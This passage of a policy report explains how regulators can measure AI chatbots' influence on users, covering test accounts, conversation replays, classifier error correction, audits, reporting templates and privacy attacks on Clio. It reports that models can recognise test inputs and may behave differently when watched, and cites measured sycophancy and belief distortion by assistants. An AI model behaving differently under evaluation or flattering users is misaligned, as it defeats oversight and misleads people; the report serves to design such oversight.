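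In September 2025, Google added "harmful manipulation" to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) covers models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. The current version, 3.1, keeps the category under misuse, so it does not obviously cover an assistant that flatters its users without anyone misusing it. Google DeepMind (2026) has described the category's threshold as exploratory. In its tests, researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to AI under different degrees of steering or to a baseline without AI, and then measure both attitudes and behaviour. They consider both how often a model tries to manipulate and how well it succeeds. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier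 Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April 2026 update an improvement but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### A regulator's own test accounts

An authority can open accounts on the public service, ask political questions and score the answers without waiting for any of these reports. This tests the whole product, including its system prompt, filters and web search, and uses no real user's data. If the provider's terms forbid accounts under assumed names, the authority will need the provider's consent or a legal basis.

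Suppose the authority opens 100 accounts and gives them varied invented histories for the memory feature to use. It prepares 20 questions whose answers should not change with the news. It asks all 20 from every account in one week before an update, and again after it. Raters who do not know when each answer was given score it from −100 (strongly favours one party) to +100 (strongly favours the other). For each account, the authority subtracts the average score before the update from the average score after it.

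The smallest shift that such a test can reliably detect depends on four quantities:

smallest shift = 2.8 × √((2s²/m + t²) / A)

Here A is the number of accounts, m is the number of answers per account in each round, s is the scatter between repeated answers to the same question, and t is how much the true shift varies between accounts. The factor 2.8 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift while keeping false alarms to 5 percent. If s is 20 points and t is 6, then with 100 accounts and 20 answers each, the sum inside the brackets is 40 + 36 = 76. Dividing by 100 gives 0.76, and the square root is about 0.87. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable shift of about 2.4 points.

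| Design | Answers per round | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accounts, each question once | 2,000 | 2.4 points |
| 100 accounts, each question five times | 10,000 | 1.9 points |
| 200 accounts, each question once | 4,000 | 1.7 points |
| 400 accounts, each question once | 8,000 | 1.2 points |

Doubling the number of accounts improves precision more than asking every question five times, and it requires fewer than half as many answers, because repeating questions reduces only the random scatter, not the differences between users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's memory effect of 0.10 standard deviations would equal 2 points here if the standard deviation were also 20. The smallest design would have about a 63 percent chance of detecting a shift of that size, and 200 accounts would have about a 90 percent chance. The values of s and t are assumptions, so the authority should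 first measure them in a small pilot.

An authority that compares each week's test results with the previous week's would make 52 comparisons a year. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it should expect two or three alarms a year even if nothing has changed. It should therefore repeat the round of tests before accusing anyone.

To detect occasional steering, the authority needs to test with ordinary conversations rather than political questions. The assistant in the Velez experiment raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations. If a real service did the same for all users, the authority would need 87 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mention. If it did so for one user in ten, the authority would need about 880, spread over many accounts. One mention proves little, because an ordinary assistant might also bring up basic income, so the authority needs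 earlier rounds of testing for comparison. If the company steered only one user in a hundred, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of 100 test accounts fell in that group. The authority would need 299 accounts to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

### Replaying old conversations

When officials test a model with invented users, they can only include questions they imagine real users ask. Providers can instead test with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed names and other identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new, unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to check the reply for 20 kinds of misconduct. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model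 would misbehave after release.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and checked its forecasts against what users later encountered. Across the pooled releases, there were 13 cases where a kind of misconduct became at least one and a half times more or less common. The replays predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7. The estimated rates were less accurate, generally within a factor of two to five, and one was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, the replay for GPT-5.4 did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

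A replay could address the election question without any conversation leaving the company. The provider would run the same October conversations twice, once with the model and prompt from before the update and once with the new ones, score both sets of replies for slant, and report the difference. But none of the categories OpenAI tracks concerns political slant; the nearest are mental health, extremism and emotional reliance. An authority could write the scoring instructions for slant and ask the provider to add them to a replay it already runs. If ChatGPT users raised elections as often as Claude users did in September 2026, 1.3 million conversations would yield about 6,600 on elections and 130 requests for a voting recommendation. That might be enough to detect a change in tone, but not a rare lapse.

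OpenAI's method left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who do not let the company use their data to improve its models. Each replay also covers only one reply, in a conversation that an older model shaped, so it cannot show how a new model's flattery would affect a user over many messages. Early attempts to simulate several turns did not meaningfully improve the team's forecasts, but those forecasts covered general misconduct rather than delusions that grow slowly.

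Outsiders can run a weaker version. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from a sample of 100,000 were wrong by a factor of about three on average for three recent models. A sample that size has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one example of a fault that occurs in 0.003 percent of conversations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that governments use this approach. However, the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, so they would help little in studying dependence.

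### Recognised, selected and blocked tests

A model may answer differently when its input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified ordinary tests as tests 99 to 100 percent of the time, but labeled only about 5 percent of real conversations and about 5 percent of replays as tests. An assistant could therefore be balanced on a standard political questionnaire and less careful when someone mentions a candidate while asking for help with a letter. A regulator can check its own tests the same way, by showing the transcripts to a separate model and rewriting the ones that look like tests, mixing political questions into chats about recipes and train times.

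Companies can also choose which results to show. A company could run ten bias tests and hand over only the best three without lying. To prevent this, an authority can require the company to file its questions, scoring rules and list of model versions before it sees any results. If the questions must stay secret, the company can file a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan instead. OpenAI's replay team came close to this standard. It froze its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the data held back to check them, and it reported that one of its preregistered hypotheses failed. However, it had updated its method after the model's release. A government that dislikes a company could also write questions that make the company's assistant look bad, so an authority should publish its questions once it has retired them.

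Providers can block or recognise test accounts. If a hundred new accounts ask the same 20 questions in the same week, an automatic system may close them as suspected fraud, even if the provider isn't trying to hide anything. A dishonest provider could leave them open and give them more careful answers. The authority can stagger the questions, vary the wording and pay for subscriptions in different places. It can also declare some accounts to the provider and keep others secret. If the declared accounts receive more balanced answers than the secret ones, the provider is probably treating them specially.

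Volunteers who use their own accounts, as in the Algorithms+Elections study, are harder to single out. But personalised answers can reveal something about a volunteer's job, health or politics, so an authority that recruits volunteers should collect only the replies to its set questions and let people delete any they don't want to share.

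## Choosing statistics that would show influence

Tests show whether an assistant can influence users, but to learn how often it does, an authority needs counts from real conversations, which only the provider can produce. If the request is vague, the authority will get a number that nobody can interpret, so much of the work is deciding exactly what to count before making the request.

### From a worry to a number

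Suppose officials worry that chatbots reinforce users' delusions. Before anyone can count cases, they have to choose a behaviour, a unit, a period and a comparison group.

A statistic meant to show influence should measure something the assistant does. The share of users who show signs of psychosis is easy to ask for, but some people would be psychotic even if chatbots did not exist. The share of conversations in which the assistant confirms a delusional belief is closer to influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude users, defines this behaviour on a four-step scale, from accurate replies to replies that confirm beliefs such as a government plot against the user. The researchers also published the instructions they gave the classifier (the language model that labels each conversation), so outsiders can dispute the wording.

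The classifier must also have the option to report that nothing happened. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small, and the results will overstate harm. In the pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the question was badly worded.

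The measured rate of a behaviour can depend heavily on whether it is counted by message, conversation or user. If 50,000 people each have 20 conversations in a week, and 1,000 of those million conversations contain the behaviour, the rate per conversation is 0.1 percent. If the 1,000 conversations belong to 1,000 different people, 2 percent of users had one. If they belong to 50 people who get such replies every time, only 0.1 percent of users did, but those 50 may be in serious trouble. Messages are a poor unit for harm that builds up slowly. In a 2026 account of its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI noted that signs of risk can be spread across messages or hidden in ordinary talk.

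Counting users with at least one flagged conversation also makes heavy users look worse than light users, because they give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless conversations, the count will wrongly include 9.5 percent of the people who had 20 harmless conversations that week.

The period a statistic covers matters for a similar reason. If 0.07 percent of users show a behaviour each week, the yearly figure could be 0.07 percent, if they are the same people every week, or about 3.6 percent, if they are different people each time. An authority can narrow this range by asking how many users are counted in two consecutive months.

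Comparing how often an assistant shows a behaviour from one month to the next can mislead, because the rate can change when the mix of topics does. Suppose an assistant shows the behaviour in 8 percent of conversations about personal matters and 0.5 percent of all others. If personal conversations grow from 10 to 20 percent of use, the overall rate rises from 1.25 to 2 percent, even though the assistant has not changed. New users can distort the trend in the same way. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through part of 2024. Habits across the whole user base shifted about three times as much as individuals' habits did, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A provider can separate these effects by reporting each topic separately and following a fixed group of users.

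For the election question, staged releases offer a better comparison. If a provider first gives an update to a randomly chosen share of its users, it can compare their replies with those other users get, as in a persuasion experiment. If each group had a million conversations and 0.51 percent concerned elections, the share Anthropic measured for Claude in September 2026, there would be 5,100 election conversations per group. If 10 percent of the old version's replies were one-sided, the comparison could reliably detect a rise of about 1.7 percentage points, provided that no small set of users supplied most of the conversations.

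### What companies have published

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, was the earliest large study of emotional use. The researchers ran 25 classifiers over more than three million conversations, without anyone reading the text, to detect cues such as loneliness, expressions of affection and the assistant's use of pet names. They focused on users of ChatGPT's voice mode, comparing a random sample with "power users" who had ranked among the top 1,000 voice users on at least one day.

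Even among about 6,000 English-speaking power users, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never. A few in the top tenth triggered it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group. An authority should therefore ask for the distribution as well as the average, for example the share of users with one, five or twenty flagged conversations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many weekly users and how many messages showed signs of three kinds of distress.

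| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, at 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column uses the size of ChatGPT's audience at the time, which Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported alongside the rates. By February 2026 the audience had passed 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At unchanged rates, 630,000 users a week would show signs of psychosis or mania. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The suicide percentage for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

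All these rates describe users. OpenAI published only relative changes for ChatGPT's own replies in real conversations. It reported that an update had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by about 65 percent for mental health and for suicide, and by about 80 percent for emotional reliance. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether the remaining failures number hundreds or hundreds of thousands a week. OpenAI also published absolute scores on deliberately difficult test conversations, where compliance on mental health rose from 27 to 92 percent, but cautioned that error rates in these tests do not represent average traffic.

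Anthropic has published more about what its assistant does. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that the assistant distorts a user's beliefs, makes moral judgements for them, or takes over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent of those on software development.

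They also searched for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018 percent, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) measured sycophancy when people asked what they should do. Claude flattered or gave in to the user in 9 percent of these conversations, with higher rates on relationships (25 percent) and spirituality (38 percent). The 9 percent applies to about 38,000 requests for guidance, found among some 639,000 conversations. If Anthropic had divided the same cases by all 639,000 conversations, it would have reported about 0.5 percent. Both figures are correct, so a company free to choose its statistics could publish whichever suited it.

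These statistics can't be used to rank companies, because OpenAI counts the users who seem attached to ChatGPT each week, while Anthropic counts conversations in which Claude might do harm.

### When most flags are false

All these figures come from classifiers, and even a good classifier is less reliable when the behaviour is rare. Two measures of its accuracy are sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and specificity, the share of harmless conversations it does not flag.

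If 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are real cases, the true rate is 0.1 percent. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90 percent flags 900 of them. If its specificity is 99.5 percent, it also flags 0.5 percent of the 999,000 harmless conversations, which is 4,995. Only 900 of the 5,895 flagged conversations, about 15 percent, are real cases. A company that published the raw flag rate would report 0.59 percent, nearly six times the true rate.

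Anyone who knows the error rates can correct this:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. The top of the fraction subtracts the false flags the classifier would produce if there were no real cases, and the bottom adjusts for the cases it misses.

The correction works only if the specificity is right, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point is as large as the rate the company is trying to measure. Suppose the company believes the specificity is 99.5 percent when it is really 99.4 percent. The classifier then flags 5,994 harmless conversations, for a total of 6,894, and the same formula gives 0.21 percent, more than double the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.6 percent, the formula gives a rate slightly below zero, which is impossible.

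Such errors distort comparisons over time less. If the classifier makes the same mistakes in both periods, the false flags largely cancel when the provider subtracts one rate from the other. The raw figures can still make a large change look small. In the example, a doubling of real cases from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would raise the flag rate only from 0.59 to 0.68 percent, an increase of about 15 percent. An update that changes the assistant's style may also change the classifier's mistakes.

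Companies have published little that would let outsiders correct for classifier errors. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease so rare that even an accurate test flags more healthy people than sick ones. It did not report sensitivity or specificity. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier with a human labeller on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The two gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and were within one step of each other 96 percent of the time. One step can separate "moderate" from "severe", so the 96 percent figure is of little use for judging the count of severe cases.

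Fifty conversations are too few to establish the classifier's specificity. Even if it had labeled all fifty correctly, its rate of false flags could still have been as high as 6 percent, about 80 times the rate of severe belief distortion the study reported. The study's own result sets a much tighter limit, because the classifier gave that label to only 0.076 percent of all conversations and so can't have applied it wrongly to more than that. We don't know how many of those roughly 1,140 conversations were real cases, or how many real cases the classifier missed. People could estimate the first number by reading a few hundred of the flagged conversations.

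### A blind sample inside the company

A regulator needs both the result and its error rates from someone other than the provider. It can appoint an auditor who works inside the provider's systems and takes only counts out of them.

The auditor, not the provider, chooses the random numbers used to select the sample. Software then draws some conversations that the classifier flagged and some that it did not, shuffles them and removes the classifier's labels. This removal is essential because readers who know that the classifier flagged a delusion are more likely to find one themselves. Two trained readers label each conversation separately, using the same written definition as the classifier.

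In the example above, the auditor could read 1,000 of the 5,895 flagged conversations and would find about 153 real cases. Scaled up to all the flagged conversations, that gives about 900 real cases, with a margin of error of about 120.

Missed cases are harder to find. The classifier in this example missed 100, which are among the 994,105 conversations it cleared. An auditor who read 3,000 of those at random would probably find none, and could conclude only that there were fewer than about 1,000. It is better to run a second, looser classifier that flags anything remotely relevant. Suppose it flags 20,000 of the cleared conversations, including 90 of the 100 missed cases. Reading 4,000 of these at random would turn up about 18, which the auditor could multiply by five to estimate 90.

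A loose filter also misses cases. Sharma and colleagues used a cheap model to discard irrelevant conversations before the full analysis. On a separate test sample, this model discarded 12 percent of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The auditor should read a few hundred of the discarded conversations to catch at least the common kinds of cases that the filter misses.

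People disagree as well, and the auditor should publish how often. OpenAI's clinicians agreed between 71 and 77 percent of the time on whether a reply to someone in distress was acceptable. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether users had completed their task in a set of conversations, and the two raters agreed on 62 percent. The classifier matched one rater 52 percent of the time and the other 39 percent. The researchers had deliberately chosen an unusual mix of conversations, and when they adjusted for the normal mix, the estimated agreement rose to 72 and 81 percent. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a description of the sample.

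In its 2025 study of emotional use, Anthropic avoided reading private chats by checking its classifiers on conversations that users chose to share, for example with the feedback button. Sharma and colleagues did the same. Users who send feedback may differ from those who don't, so the error rates may not hold for ordinary conversations. To measure the rates for ordinary conversations, an authority has to accept that an auditor will read some without the users' permission, and it needs a legal basis for that. It can keep the number small, and the audit described here would involve a little over 5,000 conversations out of a million.

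### Beliefs, causes and what happens after the chat

Even a perfectly labelled log contains only what people typed, so it doesn't record what they believed before or after a conversation unless they said so. Sharma and colleagues looked for phrases such as "you've opened my eyes" and for reports of actions that users had taken. Most of the users who appeared to have adopted a false belief expressed no regret.

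User ratings do not reliably show harmful influence. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that reported user satisfaction as evidence of safety could therefore be counting harmful conversations as successes.

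It is just as hard to identify causes from a log. Phang and colleagues found that voice conversations triggered most emotional classifiers between three and ten times as often as text conversations. When they randomly assigned people to voice or text for 28 days in a second study, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional cues. The likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, so the logs alone would not give an official good evidence that voice makes people attached.

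The same experiment found that people who used ChatGPT longer ended up lonelier and socialised less. The researchers had not assigned how long people used it, and those who socialised less at the start also tended to use it slightly more. The experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Harm that happens after a chat rarely appears in the log. Someone who sends an AI-written message and loses a friend may never tell the assistant, so Sharma and colleagues treat their figures for actual harm as a probable minimum. They also examined each conversation in isolation and could not follow a person from one to the next. In its April study, Anthropic said it could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked. A provider also has logs only from its own service, so if a user takes the same delusion to a rival chatbot, neither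 company has the whole history.

### Surveys and donated chats

Surveys can collect some information that logs lack, especially when the provider links the answers to each person's use. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 answers to a short pop-up survey of ChatGPT users, and could compare the answers with classifier results for about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers measure something real, but only for people who chose to answer. The pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode had started on phones, so the survey missed many of the people the study was about.

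A provider can reduce this bias in a way an ordinary pollster cannot, because it knows how people who ignored the survey use the service. It can compare them with those who answered and give more weight to answers from groups that responded less often. It could also ask a random group the same questions before and after an update to see whether loneliness or trust had changed. Users would have to agree to have their answers linked to their use of the service. Anthropic already tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use.

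Researchers do not need the provider when users donate their chat histories. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, used histories that a data company had collected from 2,626 people in the United States. The donors chose to share their ChatGPT or Gemini chats and received payment. The researchers received more than 1.1 million prompts without names, let only authorised staff see them, and published only aggregate results. Access to the text let two of them label 4,000 conversations by hand to train a classifier.

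The weakness of data donation is its small samples. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent a week, a group of 2,626 people would include about two with signs of psychosis or mania. To observe 100 such people in one week, a researcher would need about 143,000 donors. The real number would probably be higher, since people in a crisis are unlikely to sign up for a paid research panel, and donors can delete embarrassing chats first. Friends and relatives who appear in the chats have not agreed to the donation.

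Donated chats are more useful for studying common behaviour and for testing definitions. An authority could test its definition of "one-sided reply" on donated election chats, see where readers disagree, and fix it before asking a provider to apply it to millions of conversations. Anthropic's research partners tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection described earlier, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat heavily overrepresents expert users. A paid panel of ordinary users would be better for testing, though still imperfect.

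### A reporting template

In November 2025, King (2025) asked a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives to require developers to track and report measures of safety and of users' experiences of harm. A law worded that generally would let companies choose the definition, denominator and period for each statistic. A template would remove most of these choices. The template below uses the worked example, and its details are invented.

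| Entry | What the provider states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The definition, the classifier's full instructions and some borderline cases | The assistant agrees, without evidence, that others are plotting against the user |
| Population | Products, countries and languages covered, and what the count leaves out | Consumer app, all languages; leaves out temporary chats, 8% of use |
| Unit and period | The thing counted and the dates | Conversations, 1–7 October, plus a count of users |
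| Raw result | Sample size and number of flags | 1,000,000 sampled, 5,895 flagged |
| Error check | Who read the sample, how they chose it, what they found and how often they disagreed | Outside auditor: 153 real cases in 1,000 flagged; 18 in 4,000 from the looser filter |
| Corrected rate | The best estimate, with a range | 0.10% (0.09% to 0.11%) |
| Concentration | How many users account for the cases | 60% of cases come from 0.02% of users |
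| Comparison | The same measure for an earlier period, by topic, and for users without the latest update | 0.06% in July; no difference between users with and without the update |
| Changes | New definitions, classifiers or models since the last report | New classifier on 20 September |

A provider that has not checked its classifier should write "not measured" in the fifth row and leave the corrected rate blank, so that the authority knows the raw count might be mostly false flags.

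The last row addresses a problem OpenAI raised about its own figures. The company expects to keep improving its definitions and tools, so future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. When a provider changes a classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same sample for one reporting period and publish both results. If the old version gives 0.10 percent and the new one 0.15 percent on the same conversations, the authority knows that the new classifier caused the increase and can adjust the earlier figures.

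## Publishing conversation statistics without exposing users

A provider that reports how often its assistant misleads people has to publish figures, and often short descriptions, that come from private conversations. Leaving out names doesn't make such a report safe. Anthropic gives the example of a report on 100 conversations that shows 70 percent with low user frustration and 29 percent with medium, and omits the high category because it is too small. A reader can subtract to learn that one conversation showed high frustration. That figure alone doesn't identify the user, but if the group were a chatbot's users in one village, and the missing category were "mentioned a suicide attempt", the neighbours might work out who it was.

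Anthropic protects users by removing identifying details and dropping small groups. Google has built systems that also add random noise, which limits what anyone can learn about one person from the published results.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers uses Clio, software that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A small Claude model answers the researcher's question about each conversation with a summary of a sentence or two, under instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*).

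Clio then groups summaries with similar meanings. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means uses these embeddings to sort the summaries into a chosen number of groups. It starts with one centre for each group, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. For example, Clio put a chat from the public WildChat collection, a request for a caption for a video about marketing, in a group titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

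Next, Clio removes groups that have too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts as well because one person could fill a group with dozens of similar chats. For each remaining group, a larger model reads a sample of the summaries, not the conversations, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. This model is also instructed to omit private information.

In the last step, a model rates each description for privacy from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio deletes those that score 1 or 2. A score of 3 means the description might narrow a search to a few thousand people.

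Tamkin and colleagues estimated the computing cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so a provider could hardly refuse a request on that ground.

To measure Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on known subjects. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the correct one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as illegal drug manufacturing, it assigned 84 percent correctly. These figures cover only topics, and Anthropic warns against citing them for questions about the assistant's behaviour or the user's emotions, which are the questions an authority studying influence would ask. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a group can grow from one month to the next without any change in use. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using the groups to understand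 what each category contains.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations, a model again served as the judge and found private information in about 10 percent of the raw texts, about 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model had classified 98 percent of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had created the private examples in that test by inserting invented details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into harmless descriptions. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the model recognizes descriptions that contain no such details but combine several ordinary facts that together point to one person.

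Clio also cannot find an isolated serious case, because it reports only patterns across many conversations. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it runs Clio without the minimum group size or the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. An authority that wants to know what a company has seen should ask about these internal runs as well as the published statistics.

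### Attempts to extract private information

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how easily group summaries repeat what users typed. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial one-message conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries", such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in many of them. Any canary in a published summary proves a leak. A summary method that quotes representative messages leaked canaries in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and used a program to remove text that looked like contact details. No canaries leaked after these changes, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

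The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the stripping program had patterns written to match the canaries. The test also counts only exact copies, so it would miss a summary that described a person without quoting them, and Clio doesn't quote users. Still, the method takes little effort, and an authority could require providers to plant canaries in their own systems before each release.

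Removing identifiers from conversation logs still leaves a lot of personal information in them. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. They removed every message that a model had flagged as stating any of these facts, then asked the same model to infer the facts from the remaining messages. They scored its guesses with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of true cases the model found.

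| Attribute | Model's F1 | F1 if it always guessed the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The first 5 percent of the history was enough for most users whose country or gender the model inferred correctly. Among 212 Indian users who answered more questions, the model also inferred religion (0.71) and, less reliably, voting preference (0.52).

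The result shows that removing identifiers is weak protection on its own, so Clio's users depend heavily on the grouping for their privacy. It doesn't show that group descriptions expose users, because the model was given whole histories, whereas Clio reduces each conversation to a sentence or two and never publishes that summary.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked the grouping on a copy of Clio they ran themselves. In each trial they added one invented medical conversation to 1,000 chats from WildChat. They also planted chats written to land in the same group as the patient's and make the group's description reveal the illness. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, as an acquaintance might.

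When Claude models ran the system, the attacker named the right illness for 39 of 100 patients. A model that guessed from the known facts alone got 22 right. Systems built on other companies' models leaked more, up to 81 with Qwen. A more cautious attack answered only when a description clearly matched the patient. With Claude models, it answered for 17 patients and was right every time.

Larger samples protected users better. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious attack produced an answer for 26 percent of patients if Clio analysed 1,000 chats, 8 percent at 10,000 and 2 percent at 100,000. Even at 100,000, all of its answers were correct.

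Across four families of models, the researchers extracted an illness from 163 group descriptions, and Clio's final privacy check rejected none of them. The model running the check gave more than half of them the top score of 5, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that the ages, genders and symptoms were common.

Anthropic judged an attack using planted chats possible but far too difficult for the reward, since an attacker would not know the study's questions or dates, and few planted chats would survive random sampling. Before releasing the results of its pilot, it asked a privacy group at Imperial College London to try to identify users, but this audit did not cover planted chats. The group had two weeks, the published descriptions and $1,000 in Claude credits. It identified nobody, though it linked one description to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to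 raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's details in advance, and that malicious users already run automated chats in huge numbers. Kairouz also helped write Urania, Google's competing system, so he is not neutral. Nobody has published an attack on the live system, and each study in Anthropic's pilot used far more conversations than the largest sample in the experiment.

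Attackers are a greater concern for a regulator than for Anthropic. If a law requires the same statistics for the first week of every month, attackers know in advance what will be measured and when. An auditor could make the sampling dates unpredictable by choosing them at random after the month has ended.

### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Let D be a set of data and D′ the same set without one person. A publishing method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

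Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and it can be zero.

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. If an employer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an employee is among the users counted as discussing suicide, the published count can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7 percent, whatever else the employer knows. If ε were 10, the estimate could rise above 99 percent, so a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε has told readers very little about how well it protects users.

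The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to meet the definition for a count. The provider adds a random number z, which is usually near zero and can be positive or negative, with probability density

(ε / 2Δ) × e^(−ε|z|/Δ)

Here Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one person can change the published figures, summed across all of them. Removing a person shifts the curve by at most Δ, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt/Δ). This equals 5 percent when t ≈ 3Δ/ε, so the noise falls within that margin 95 percent of the time.

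If each user counts once and ε is 1, the margin of error is 3. A national count of 10,000 could then be published as any number from 9,997 to 10,003, too small a difference to affect analysis, but a town's count of 5 could be published as any number from 2 to 8, which is too imprecise to be useful. The noise has to be this large to hide whether any one of the five took part.

Publishing more figures requires more noise, because the privacy losses add up. If each user can appear in 20 categories, Δ rises to 20. If a provider publishes weekly and wants a total ε of 1 for the year, each week's release can use an ε of only 1/52.

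| What the provider publishes, with a total ε of 1 | Margin that holds 95% of the noise |
|---|---|
| One count, each user counted once | 3 |
| 20 categories, each user in up to 20 | 60 |
| 52 weekly counts, each user counted once a week | 156 |
| 52 weekly tables of 20 categories | about 3,100 |

An authority can reduce these margins by asking for less detailed statistics. If the provider counts each user only in their most frequent category, the margin for the 20-category table falls from 60 to 3, but the table no longer shows which categories overlap. Publishing quarterly counts instead of 52 weekly ones would cut the margin from 156 to 12. For long series, the provider can also use noise that follows a bell curve, which would reduce the margin for the weekly counts to about 75 if the provider accepts a δ of one in a million.

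Privacy noise would barely affect a single national comparison on the election question. In the staged release described earlier, each group had about 5,100 election conversations, and roughly 510 of them had one-sided replies. If each conversation came from a different user, chance could move that figure by about 42 in either direction, and privacy noise would add only 3. Classifier error would usually be a bigger problem than the noise. The noise becomes the main obstacle when the authority wants the same figure every week for every state, age group and topic.

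The authority should set ε and the unit of protection. Otherwise, a company could hide an embarrassing figure by choosing a tiny ε, which adds a lot of noise, and be praised for protecting privacy.

### Formal guarantees for text

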